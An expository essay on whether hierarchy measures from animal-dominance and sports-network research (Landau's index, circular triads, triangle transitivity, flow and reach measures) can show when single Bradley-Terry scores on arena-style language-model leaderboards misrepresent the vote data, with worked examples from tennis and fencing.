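# Can hierarchy measures from sports networks show when a single score misrepresents a ranking of language models?

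## What a single score per model claims

Language models write text in reply to prompts, and most prompts have no answer key, so one common way to compare models is to have people judge their answers. In arena-style evaluation, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and records which is better. A leaderboard turns many thousands of these votes into one score per model and sorts the models by it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known platform of this kind, which opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The project later became a company, LMArena, which is now called Arena.

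The problem of reducing many head-to-head results to one order is much older than language models. Zoologists studying animal dominance, and later researchers of networks and sport, built measures of how closely a set of wins and losses follows a single order. Whether readers can use those measures to tell when a leaderboard is misleading depends on what its scores imply, which is considerably more than an order.

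### From votes to points

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a voter reads answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one, and only then learns the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings, and that the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. The design that Chiang and colleagues described also has "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for voters who cannot choose.

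The obvious summary would be each model's share of wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long critique of Arena's practices, explain why that is naive: a raw win rate takes no account of how strong the opponents were. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each model A a score s(A) and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing (so 75% means odds of 3 to 1):

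ln odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B)

A computer looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which makes small examples easy to check by hand. Only differences between scores matter, so the platform has to fix one model's score.

Leaderboards print the scores on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

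P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

On the chess scale, one unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points. Arena says it multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls purely cosmetic. This gives the chess scale if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms.

Elo's own system instead updates ratings after each game, moving a player's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size and the result is 1, ½ or 0. With K = 32, a player rated 1600 who loses to one rated 1500 drops 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, which makes sense for chess players who improve but much less sense for a model that stays the same from vote to vote. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena once published such Elo scores and switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better for statistical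 estimation.

The gaps at the top of a leaderboard are small on this scale. In one Arena table, the leader has 1526 points, the runner-up 1516 and the tenth model 1491. The 10-point lead implies that the leader wins 51.4% of its matchups with the runner-up, and the 35-point lead implies that it wins 55% against the tenth model.

### How Arena treats ties, uneven pairings and style

In the fit, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a decisive vote has weight 2 and a tie enters as one win and one loss with weight 1 each. A tie therefore counts as half a win for both sides, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as Arena's rule. The choice matters because ties are common. In the log of 1.8 million Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, voters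 called a tie in 35% of the contests between unrelated models. Suppose that in 100 votes A wins 45, B wins 20 and 35 are ties. Counting ties as half wins gives A a 62.5% win rate and a lead of 89 points. Dropping them gives A 69% and a lead of 141 points. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a check on the scores has to use the same tie rule as the fit.

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair, to estimate the scores the fit would give if all pairs met equally often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a revised scheme from July 2025 that weights battles inversely to how frequently they appear, partly because new models have few votes and retired ones can collect no more. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI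 Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities. That can only hold for pairs with some chance of meeting. A model that left the site last year will never face one that arrived this year, and reweighting cannot replace the missing votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, and argue that such removals can break the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry fit.

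Style control changes what the score means. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the regression for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists:

ln odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + style terms

Arena's style adjustment divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length was the dominant style factor. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A gap between two style-controlled scores thus predicts the win rate for answers of similar length and formatting, which may be far from the win rate in the actual votes. Arena publishes its text, vision,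 search and document boards with and without the adjustment, and the unadjusted version is the right one to compare with raw win counts.

Since May 2026 the pool has also included votes from ordinary chats. Arena turns 10% of single-model sessions into battles between two randomly sampled models and discards those where the user skips the vote, so this stream contains no ties. For the text, vision, search and document boards, the fit has two extra terms to account for biases in these votes towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena has published its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, so outsiders can rerun the fit on the votes it releases.

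Each score comes with a confidence interval. Arena uses these intervals to compute a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold if its own score were at one end of its interval and every other model's score were at the opposite end. In the table above, the leader scores 1526±7, so its score could be as low as 1519. Only the runner-up, at 1516±7, could score higher than that, so the leader's rank spread is 1 to 2.

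Chiang and colleagues point out that their method of computing these intervals stays valid even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, the interval is for the best-fitting score. A narrow interval shows that the votes determine that score precisely, but one score per model may still fit the votes poorly.

### The product rule

Take three models. The log-odds of A over C are s(A) − s(C), which is the same as [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)]. The score of B cancels. Log-odds therefore add along a chain, and odds multiply:

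odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Under the product rule, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100. Each lead corresponds to odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% win rate. The odds of A beating C must then be 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1, which is a 76% win rate. The scores imply this win rate even if A and C have never been compared directly.

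Conversely, if the product rule holds for every three models, one Bradley-Terry score per model is enough. We can give any one model a score of zero and score each of the others by its log-odds against that model. The difference between any two models' scores then equals the log-odds between them. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, and evidence against either is evidence against both.

Giving each model a single score is a strong claim. The log that Bakshi and colleagues used covers 129 models, which form 8,256 pairs. With one model's score fixed as the reference, the other 128 scores have to account for all 8,256 win rates. This restriction is also the reason to use single scores, because only 2,650 of the pairs had 50 or more decisive votes. For the rest, the leaderboard relies heavily on results against shared opponents. If the product rule fails, errors in those inferred win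 rates would be hard to detect.

### An order needs much less

The same votes can be drawn as two networks, which help to distinguish an order from a set of scores. In the *vote network*, each model is a node and arrows record every win, so two models that have each beaten the other have arrows both ways. The *majority network* keeps one arrow per pair, from the model with more wins to the other.

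Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 55 of 100. The vote network has six arrows, with weights 60 and 40, 60 and 40, and 55 and 45. The majority network has three arrows, from A to B, B to C, and A to C, which agree with the order A, B, C and form no cycle. But the product rule fails, because A has odds of 1.5 against B and B has odds of 1.5 against C, so A should have odds of 2.25 against C and win 69% of the time, not 55%. The majority network cannot show this discrepancy, since it would look the same if all three win rates were 99%.

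*Weak stochastic transitivity* does hold here. It means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. This is the weakest condition that guarantees an overall order, possibly with ties, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, a statistical paper that applies its method to animal dominance. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. A moderate version requires only that the rate be at least as high as the smaller. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form, but the converse does not hold.

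The grades come apart clearly if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time:

| Condition | How often A must beat C |
| --- | --- |
| Product rule | exactly 77.8% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |

Below 50%, the three majorities form a cycle, so no order fits them. At any value above 50% other than 77.8%, a correct order exists, but a single score per model gives the wrong odds.

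### Four ways a score can mislead

The majority results may form cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of an equal number of votes, every model wins as often as it loses. The fit then gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, although the votes split 60 to 40. Uneven vote counts make this worse. If the pair A and B has ten times as many votes as each of the other two pairs, an unweighted fit puts A about 60 points above B, with C halfway between, although C beats A. That order comes entirely from the uneven vote counts. Weighting the pairs equally restores the three-way tie, which is less misleading but still describes none of the three matchups.

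A single score per model can put models in the right order and still imply the wrong win rates. In the 60%, 60% and 55% example, with equal votes per pair, the fitted scores rank the models correctly, with 35 points between adjacent models. But they imply win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, each off by five points. Real votes show errors of similar size. Bakshi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Such errors don't matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better, but they might matter to someone deciding whether an upgrade is worth its price.

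Averages can also hide disagreement between groups of voters or kinds of prompt. If half the votes come from programmers, who prefer A to B 70% of the time, and half from other users, who prefer B 60% of the time, then A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. That lead is wrong for both groups, yet the pooled votes may contain no cycle and satisfy the product rule exactly.

Finally, there may be too few votes to determine the order. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, but 1,000 votes spread evenly over 100 opponents is only ten per pair. If A's true win rate against B is 55%, B is ahead after ten votes 26% of the time, and the two are tied another 23%. After 100 votes, B is still ahead about 13% of the time. The scores are steadier because they pool results from many opponents, but the lead at the top can still be very thin. Huang and colleagues could change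 the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena by dropping 0.003% of the votes. They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so this is a worst case, not an estimate of ordinary sampling error.

Zoologists built their hierarchy measures for the first of these problems, majority results that form cycles. A count of cycles in the majority network does not use the margins or any information about who voted or on what, so it cannot detect wrong odds or a divided electorate. With too few votes, cycles can also appear by chance, even among models that have a consistent order.

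## Counting circular results: Landau's index and its relatives

A *circular triad* is a set of three competitors in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these results. Zoologists count the circular triads in the majority network and convert the count into a *linearity index* between 0 and 1.

### From win totals to circular triads

H. G. Landau of the University of Chicago introduced the best-known index in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies* (1951). Landau wanted one number to describe the structure of a society, such as a flock of hens with its pecking order. Edmund Landau, whose 1895 method for scoring chess tournaments Sinn and Ziegler (2022) describe in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank*, was a different person.

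For n models, let Vᵢ be the number of rivals that model i beats in the majority network. Then

h = 12/(n³ − n) × Σ (Vᵢ − (n−1)/2)²

Models beat (n−1)/2 rivals on average, so h measures how widely their win totals spread around that average. In a perfect order, the totals are n−1, n−2 and so on down to 0. This is the widest possible spread, and the factor in front scales h so that it equals 1 in this case. If every model beats exactly half its rivals, h is 0.

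The formula doesn't mention circular triads, but the win totals determine their number. In any triad that is not circular, exactly one model beats the other two. A model with Vᵢ wins is therefore the top of Vᵢ(Vᵢ−1)/2 such triads, one for each pair of rivals it beats. Subtracting these from the number of all triads leaves T, the number of circular ones:

T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ Vᵢ(Vᵢ−1)/2

Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, proves the same result by counting defeats instead of wins.

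The win totals always add up to n(n−1)/2, the number of pairs, so both formulas depend on the results only through the sum of the Vᵢ². Solving the second formula for that sum gives

Σ Vᵢ² = n(n−1)(2n−1)/6 − 2T

and therefore

Σ (Vᵢ − (n−1)/2)² = Σ Vᵢ² − n(n−1)²/4 = (n³ − n)/12 − 2T

So each circular triad takes exactly 2 off the sum of squares. Multiplying by 12/(n³ − n) gives

h = 1 − 24T/(n³ − n)

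The psychologists' version is slightly older. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith wanted to know how reliable a judge of paired comparisons was. They divided T by the largest value it can take and called the result the *coefficient of consistency*, written ζ:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) restates the formula for T_max, which is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. For odd n, ζ and h are therefore equal. For even n, each model has an odd number of rivals and cannot beat exactly half of them, so h never reaches 0. Its minimum is 3/(n² − 1), which is 0.03 for ten models.

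If every pair has a winner, any cycle longer than three contains a circular triad, so counting triads is enough to detect whether any cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to a triad, so T = 0 guarantees a perfect order.

### One upset among ten models

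If ten models are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, their win totals are 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Each of the eight models in between loses to the first and beats the last, so each forms a circular triad with those two, and T = 8. Then h = 1 − 192/990 = 0.81. Ten models can form at most 40 circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 8/40 = 0.80.

How much an upset lowers h depends on how far apart the two models are in the ranking. If the third model beats the first, there is one circular triad and h is 0.98. If the second beats the first, there are no circular triads, because the two models just swap places. A single upset between distant models can therefore produce a low h, while a lot of disorder among neighbouring models lowers it only slightly. Suppose ten models form three groups of three, with the tenth model alone at the bottom. Each group beats everything below it,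 and the three models within each group beat each other in a circle. Nine of the ten models have no definite rank, but there are only three circular triads and h is 0.93. The board with h = 0.81 would be much more useful for choosing between the top three models, because only its top place is in doubt.

Ties in the majority network are common when votes are few, and they need a separate rule. Kułakowski shows that the coefficient of consistency, ζ, does not work with ties unless it is modified. Suppose model A beats B, C beats D, and the other four pairs are tied. Every triad is then inconsistent, because two of its models are tied with the third but not with each other. This gives four inconsistent triads, but the formula's maximum for four models is two, so ζ would be −1. Kułakowski builds a new index whose maximum accounts for ties. On a leaderboard, it is simpler to treat the result of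 a tied pair as still unknown.

### Pairs that never met

Landau's formula needs a result for every pair. If two models have not met and we give neither a win, the win totals fall below (n−1)/2 and the spread around that figure grows. Ten models with no votes would have h = 2.45, which is meaningless because the index should not exceed 1.

Appleby suggested in 1983 that each side should get half a win. de Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies*, showed that this makes the index systematically too low. His alternative is to settle each unknown pair by a coin toss, repeat this many times and average the results. The average has a simple form, which Valente, Deniz and colleagues (2022), in *socialh*, give in their description of a software package for cattle researchers:

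h′ = h + 6u/(n³ − n)

Here u is the number of unknown pairs, and h is the value with half wins. The extra term comes from the coin tosses. Each toss moves two win totals by half a win, one up and the other down, which adds ½ to the sum of squares on average. Landau's formula multiplies that sum by 12, so the coefficient in the extra term is 12 × ½ = 6.

The correction is usually small. For 37 young bulls competing at feed bins, Valente and colleagues got 0.318 for h and 0.332 for h′, which corresponds to 114 unknown or tied pairs out of 666. More importantly, coin tosses create circular triads of their own. Suppose five of our ten models left the site before the other five arrived, and each set of five is in perfect order. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have never met. With half wins h is 0.24, and h′ is 0.39, although not a single result contradicts an order. (Giving no wins for the missing pairs happens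 to produce exactly 1.00, which is no better founded.)

Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, proposed a measure that needs no filling in. *Triangle transitivity* uses only complete triads, those in which all three pairs have met, and gives the share that are not circular. In the example all 20 complete triads are in order, so the share is 100%. If coin tosses decide everything, the share is 75% on average whatever the size of the group, because two of the eight possible outcomes of a triad are circular. Researchers often rescale it:

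t = 4 × (share of complete triads in order − 0.75)

so that 0 is the coin-toss level and 1 means no circular triads. Both versions go by the same name, and a "triangle transitivity of 0.90" could mean that 90% of the triads are in order or that 97.5% are.

The constant baseline is an advantage over h, whose average value when coin tosses decide the results is 3/(n+1), or 0.27 for ten models and 0.02 for 129. Shizuka and McDonald also used 101 published tables of animal contests to show that the usual algorithms understate how orderly groups are, particularly large ones, where more pairs never meet. Zoologists had been puzzled that hierarchies seemed to become less linear in larger groups, and much of that pattern could be an artefact of filling in the missing results at random.

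Landau's h′ and triangle transitivity can differ widely for the same group. Norscia and Palagi (2015), in *The socio-matrix reloaded*, observed 13 ring-tailed lemurs and recorded no contest for 21% of pairs. The group's h′ was 0.69, although 99.6% of its complete triads were transitive. Crisp, Brent and Carter (2021), in *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats*, recorded contests over food for 66% of the pairs in their colony, and found an h′ of only 0.30 but a triangle transitivity of 0.90. Missing pairs don't fully explain the bats' low h′, since the colony was near the bottom of published animal groups on both measures. Both values also rose as Crisp and colleagues included more of their observations. Triangle transitivity avoids the problem of pairs that never met, but a pair that met only once or twice can still have its arrow pointing the wrong way.

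Ignoring incomplete triads also has a drawback, because longer cycles can be missed. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A has never met C and B has never met D, the network contains a cycle but no complete triad. Triangle transitivity then cannot be calculated, but flow hierarchy, which uses cycles of any length, does detect the cycle.

### How orderly real contests are

Animal groups almost always have fewer circular triads than chance would produce. McDonald and Shizuka (2012) compared 40 datasets, on animals from ants to elephants, with random networks and found this in every dataset. For a larger study, *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, Shizuka and McDonald (2015) collected 172 groups from 113 studies, leaving out groups of five or fewer animals and those with fewer than two observed contests per animal. For each group, they kept the pairs that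 had met and randomized the direction of every arrow 1,000 times. Circular triads were rarer than in the random versions in 99% of the groups. The clear exception was a captive group of female western lowland gorillas, which had more circular triads than expected.

How rare circular triads were relative to chance depended on the share of pairs that researchers had seen interact, not on the kind of animal or whether the group was captive or wild. The larger the share, the rarer the triads, with a rank correlation of −0.68. The number of contests watched per pair accounted for about half the variation in that share. Shizuka and McDonald conclude that some apparent differences between animal societies may reflect how long researchers observed them. They also warn that the relation may partly reflect the method, because a network with few missing pairs leaves less room for other patterns. Either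 way, two leaderboards with different amounts of voting are not directly comparable on these measures.

The 99% is a weaker standard for leaderboards than it sounds, because it compares real groups with ones where every result is a coin toss. Any set of language models that differ clearly in quality should pass that test. Passing is little evidence that the order holds among the best models, and it gives no information about the odds of one model beating another.

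Contests between language models have also produced few circular results. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight models played Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, against each other. The majority network had no cycles, so h was 1. Luck is not a plausible explanation even with only eight models, because if coin tosses decided every pair, only about one in 6,700 networks of that size would have no cycles. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), 11 models debated exam questions in pairs, and the head-to-head results were over 98% transitive. If that is a share of triads, at most three of the 165 were circular and h was at least 0.945. However, these were games and debates with a winner, and stronger debaters typically won 70–90% of the time, whereas the leaders of a chat leaderboard are much more evenly matched.

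### What happens as the field grows

The value of the index depends partly on how many competitors there are. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate this effect from the rest by working with r, the share of all triads that are circular:

ζ = 1 − r × f(n), where f(n) = n(n−1)(n−2) / (6 × T_max)

The factor f(n) is 3 for ten competitors and rises towards 4 as the field grows, so in a large field ζ is close to 1 − 4r. If 4% of triads are circular, ζ is 0.88 with ten competitors and 0.84 with a very large number. The factor therefore has little effect on ζ, which depends mainly on how r changes as competitors join.

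Pokharel and colleagues prove that r shrinks quickly under a Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between neighbouring scores. A circular triad needs at least one upset, and the chance of an upset falls exponentially with the gap between the two competitors' scores, so nearly all circular triads involve close neighbours. The number of circular triads therefore grows in proportion to n, while T_max grows with n³, so 1 − ζ falls in proportion to 1/n². In one of their simulations, 30 competitors have scores 0.3 apart in log-odds (52 Elo points) and each pair meets once, which gives ζ = 0.86. With 300 competitors at the same spacing, ζ would be 0.998.

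That growth depends on the range of ratings widening from about 1,500 points to more than 15,000. A leaderboard's range doesn't widen like this, because many new models rate between existing ones. If the 300 competitors are spread over the original 1,500 points, ζ is about 0.82, slightly lower than with 30. So even if one score per model is exactly right, the index can rise, fall or stay the same as competitors are added.

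Pokharel and colleagues also give an estimator for sparse data. If each pair is compared with probability p, regardless of its result, a triad is complete (all three of its pairs are available) with probability p³. The share of complete triads that are circular then estimates r without bias, and multiplying it by f(n) estimates ζ. This is Shizuka and McDonald's rescaled triangle transitivity with the exact factor for n in place of 4. In the simulation with 30 competitors, the average estimate stayed close to 0.86 even when only 20% of pairs were available. Individual estimates were noisier at that level because only about 32 of the 4,060 triads are complete.

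The condition about p fails on Arena, because which models are compared depends on when they were on the site and how often the site chose them. In the log that Bakshi and colleagues studied, 32% of the pairs had at least 50 decisive votes. If those pairs were a random selection, about 11,600 of the 349,504 triads would be complete, more than enough for a precise estimate. But the estimate describes models that were on the site at the same time and had many votes, and it may not hold for the rest.

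Pokharel and colleagues then applied the coefficient to language models as judges. They asked three small open models (Llama 3 8B, a version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5 7B) which of two people needed help more urgently. The people were applicants for homeless services in St. Louis, in three datasets (single adults, families and young people), and 500 emergency department patients. Each judge compared about 40% of the pairs in two separate runs. The researchers computed ζ and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from the two runs agreed. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

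| Data | ζ: DeepSeek | ζ: Llama | ζ: Qwen | τ: DeepSeek | τ: Llama | τ: Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young people | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Families | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

For single adults, Llama again had the highest coefficient, at 0.93, and Qwen's rankings again agreed best between runs. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that consistency within a run and agreement between runs are separate qualities, and recommend checking both. This reasoning is sound, because a judge that invents a random order for each run and sticks to it has ζ = 1 but produces worthless rankings. Their data give weaker support to the contrast between Llama and Qwen. Llama has the highest ζ in every case, but Qwen's advantage on τ is 0.002 or less over Llama for young people and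 over both rivals for emergency patients. Each τ also comes from a single pair of runs, so only the gap for families is large enough to take seriously.

They also found that r stayed roughly constant as they ranked more people, and took this as evidence that the judges' errors do not fit a Bradley-Terry pattern. I don't think this follows, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one fixed dataset. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole dataset, whatever process produced the results.

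The level of the coefficient doesn't settle the matter either. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya work out the case where the better competitor wins with the same probability p at any distance. The expected share of circular triads is then p(1−p), and ζ tends to (2p−1)². A judge that gets 4% of comparisons wrong, however easy they are, would have a coefficient of about 0.85. The crowded Bradley-Terry field above had 0.82, but almost all its upsets are between near-equals. The difference matters to anyone relying on the ranking, because confusing two similar patients is far less serious than putting the least urgent patient ahead of the most urgent one.

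### Why a large board hides its top

The Arena log above has 129 models, so T_max is 89,440. The ten best models can form at most 40 circular triads among themselves. If they form all 40 and everything else on the board is in perfect order, the top ten have no meaningful order, because each beats four or five of the other nine. Yet h for the whole board is still 1 − 40/89,440, or 0.9996.

The table shows how this happens. It starts with the ten circular models and adds weaker ones below them, in perfect order.

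| Models on the board | Circular triads | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.992 |
| 129 | 40 | 0.9996 |

Nothing about the top ten changes from row to row. Each added model brings more transitive triads, most of which show only that a good model beats a bad one. Triangle transitivity has the same problem because it also averages over triads from the whole leaderboard.

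If the 129th model beats the first on an otherwise perfectly ordered board, that single result creates 127 circular triads, three times as many as the top ten can produce among themselves. Valente and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that h above 0.9 generally means a strongly linear hierarchy. The rule works tolerably for a dozen hens, but it is useless here because this board could contain up to 8,943 circular triads and still pass.

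Also computing the index for the top group alone, using only the results between its members, reveals the problem. In the example, h = 0.03 for the top ten. Because the group's size can change the answer, it is best to choose it before looking at the results or to report several sizes.

Landau's h is harder to interpret for small groups. With five models it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a single circular triad lowers it from 1 to 0.8. With ten models, h averages 0.27 if coin tosses decide every result, so an h of 0.3 in a top ten is barely different from no order. The leaders also have similar scores, which makes accidental cycles likely. The 10-point lead in the Arena table implies that the stronger model should win 51.4% of its votes against the weaker one, yet the weaker one would still be ahead after 100 votes about 35% of the time. A low index for the top group therefore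 shows that its head-to-head results do not support a clear order, but more votes might still produce one.

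## Flow and reach measures, as used on tennis and fencing

Landau's index needs a result for nearly every pair. Other measures of hierarchy, from network science, follow chains of results and still work when most pairs have never met. Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025) applied three of them to professional tennis and fencing in *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*. They also computed Elo scores from the same matches, so their study is a useful trial run for applying the measures to leaderboards.

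### Eight competitions, one year at a time

The eight competitions are men's and women's tennis, and men's and women's foil, épée and sabre fencing. The data contain about 353,000 tennis matches from 1968 to 2024 and 320,000 fencing bouts from 2015 to 2024. Asztalos and colleagues kept only elite events, because lower-level events have less reliable records and players who are closer in ability.

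Each year of results forms a network with an arrow from the winner of every match to the loser. Repeated wins make an arrow heavier, and a pair that split its matches has arrows both ways, so this is the sporting counterpart of a vote network. Each network covers a year because the official tennis and fencing rankings also count the last 12 months.

These networks are sparse. The men's tennis data average about 3,400 matches a year, but even 200 players would form 19,900 pairs, so most pairs never meet in a given year.

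### Flow hierarchy, reaching centrality and random walks

*Flow hierarchy* is the share of arrows that belong to no cycle:

FH = (arrows in no cycle) / (all arrows)

*Detecting Evolving Patterns of Self-Organizing Networks by Flow Hierarchy Measurement* (Luo and Magee, 2010) proposed flow hierarchy for networks that carry a flow, such as energy through a food web. Flow hierarchy is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if every arrow is part of one. The software package NetworkX computes it by sorting the nodes into *strongly connected components*, groups whose members can all reach each other by following arrows. An arrow is part of a cycle exactly when both its ends are in the same component.

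*Global reaching centrality* comes from Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy Measure for Complex Networks*. A competitor's reach is the share of the others that it can get to by following arrows from winner to loser. Mones and colleagues allowed paths of any length. Asztalos and colleagues stopped at two steps, so a player reaches the opponents they beat and the opponents those players beat. For N competitors,

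2RC(i) = (others that i reaches in one or two steps) / (N − 1)

GRC = Σ (highest 2RC − 2RC(i)) / (N − 1)

GRC is large when a few competitors reach much further than the rest. It equals 1 for a star, in which one competitor beats all the others and they have no wins. *Advantages of hierarchical organization*, by Zafeiris and Vicsek, gives averages of 0.997 for tree-shaped networks and 0.058 for random ones, using unlimited reach. A complete set of results in perfect order falls between these, because GRC is highest when one competitor dominates. With N competitors, the one in place k reaches the N − k below it, so GRC = N/(2(N − 1)), which is 0.56 for ten competitors and close to 0.5 for a large field.

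*Random walk hierarchy* is the work of Czégel and Palla (2015), in *Random walk hierarchy measure*. Imagine walkers who step from a loser to someone who beat that loser, and so drift towards the top. A walker at j moves to i, one of the players who beat j, with probability

P(j → i) = 1 / (number of players who beat j × number of players i beat)

and otherwise stays put. In each round, new walkers with a total weight of f join, spread evenly over the network. Everyone then takes a step, and the total is scaled back to 1. Czégel and Palla set f = e^(1/4) − 1, or 0.28, so that a walker's weight falls to 37% after four steps. The shares of walkers eventually settle. A player's settled share is their *random walk centrality*, and the measure for the whole network is

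RWH = (standard deviation of the shares) / (mean share)

This is 0 if all the shares are equal, and it can exceed 1.

Dividing by the number of players that player i beat makes sense for the organisations Czégel and Palla had in mind, where a manager with many subordinates has less time for each. It also gives multi-level pyramids higher values than chains or stars, as they intended. In sport, though, a player who has beaten more opponents gains less from each win.

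The three measures can disagree even when the order is not in doubt. Suppose ten competitors are in perfect order, and compare a network in which only neighbours in the ranking have met with one in which everyone has:

| Pairs that have met | Flow hierarchy | Reaching centrality (two steps) | Random walk hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours only (9 arrows) | 1 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| All pairs (45 arrows) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

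The 36 extra results all agree with the order, but adding them raises reaching centrality from almost zero and cuts random walk hierarchy by more than half. Both values are hard to interpret unless we know which pairs have met.

### Real and randomised networks

For this reason, researchers usually compare a network with randomised versions of itself. Mones and colleagues found a seemingly high reaching centrality of 0.598 in one internet network, but its randomised versions averaged 0.597.

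Asztalos and colleagues randomised the networks in two ways. The Erdős–Rényi model keeps only the number of players and arrows, and draws both ends of every arrow at random. The configuration model also keeps each player's number of wins and losses. It repeatedly picks two matches and swaps their losers, so each winner is now recorded as beating the other's opponent.

In men's tennis, all three measures were far above the Erdős–Rényi values in every year. Flow hierarchy and random walk hierarchy were also higher than in the configuration model every year, random walk hierarchy by a wide margin, but reaching centrality was about the same and in some years lower. Players' win and loss totals were therefore enough to explain the reaching centrality of men's tennis. In men's sabre, all three measures were higher than in both kinds of randomised network every year, though the gap was smaller for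 the configuration model.

Asztalos and colleagues could not say whether tennis or sabre fencing is more hierarchical. Random walk hierarchy was higher in tennis, reaching centrality was higher in sabre, and flow hierarchy was about equal in the two. They also looked for a pyramid shape, with few players at the top and many below, and found no universal pattern. They attribute the conflicting values to differences in how the two sports organise their tournaments.

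### Pools and knockouts

A tennis tournament is a knockout, so the loser of each match is eliminated. A fencing tournament starts with pools of five to seven fencers who all meet each other, and then continues as a knockout. A pool of seven has 21 bouts and 35 triads, any of which can be circular. A single knockout cannot contain a cycle, however random the results, and it has no complete triads because any three players have at most two matches among them before two of them are eliminated.

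Suppose eight equally good players hold a knockout and every match is a coin toss. Flow hierarchy is 1. The champion beats three players, who between them have beaten three more, and so reaches six of the other seven. The runner-up reaches three, the two losing semi-finalists reach one each and the other four reach nobody. The shortfalls from the champion's six are 3, 5, 5 and four times 6, a total of 37, so

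GRC = 37 / (7 × 7) = 0.76

If the same eight players all played each other and every result fit a single ranking, the value would be only 0.57. A knockout between equally strong players can therefore look more hierarchical than a perfectly ordered round robin, purely because of its schedule.

Asztalos and colleagues built separate networks from the pool and knockout bouts in men's sabre. Flow hierarchy and random walk hierarchy were clearly higher for the knockouts, but they were also higher in the matching configuration-model networks, and Asztalos and colleagues attribute the difference to the tree shape of a knockout. All three measures exceeded their values in Erdős–Rényi networks by more in the pools than in the knockouts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that pool results were more decisive.

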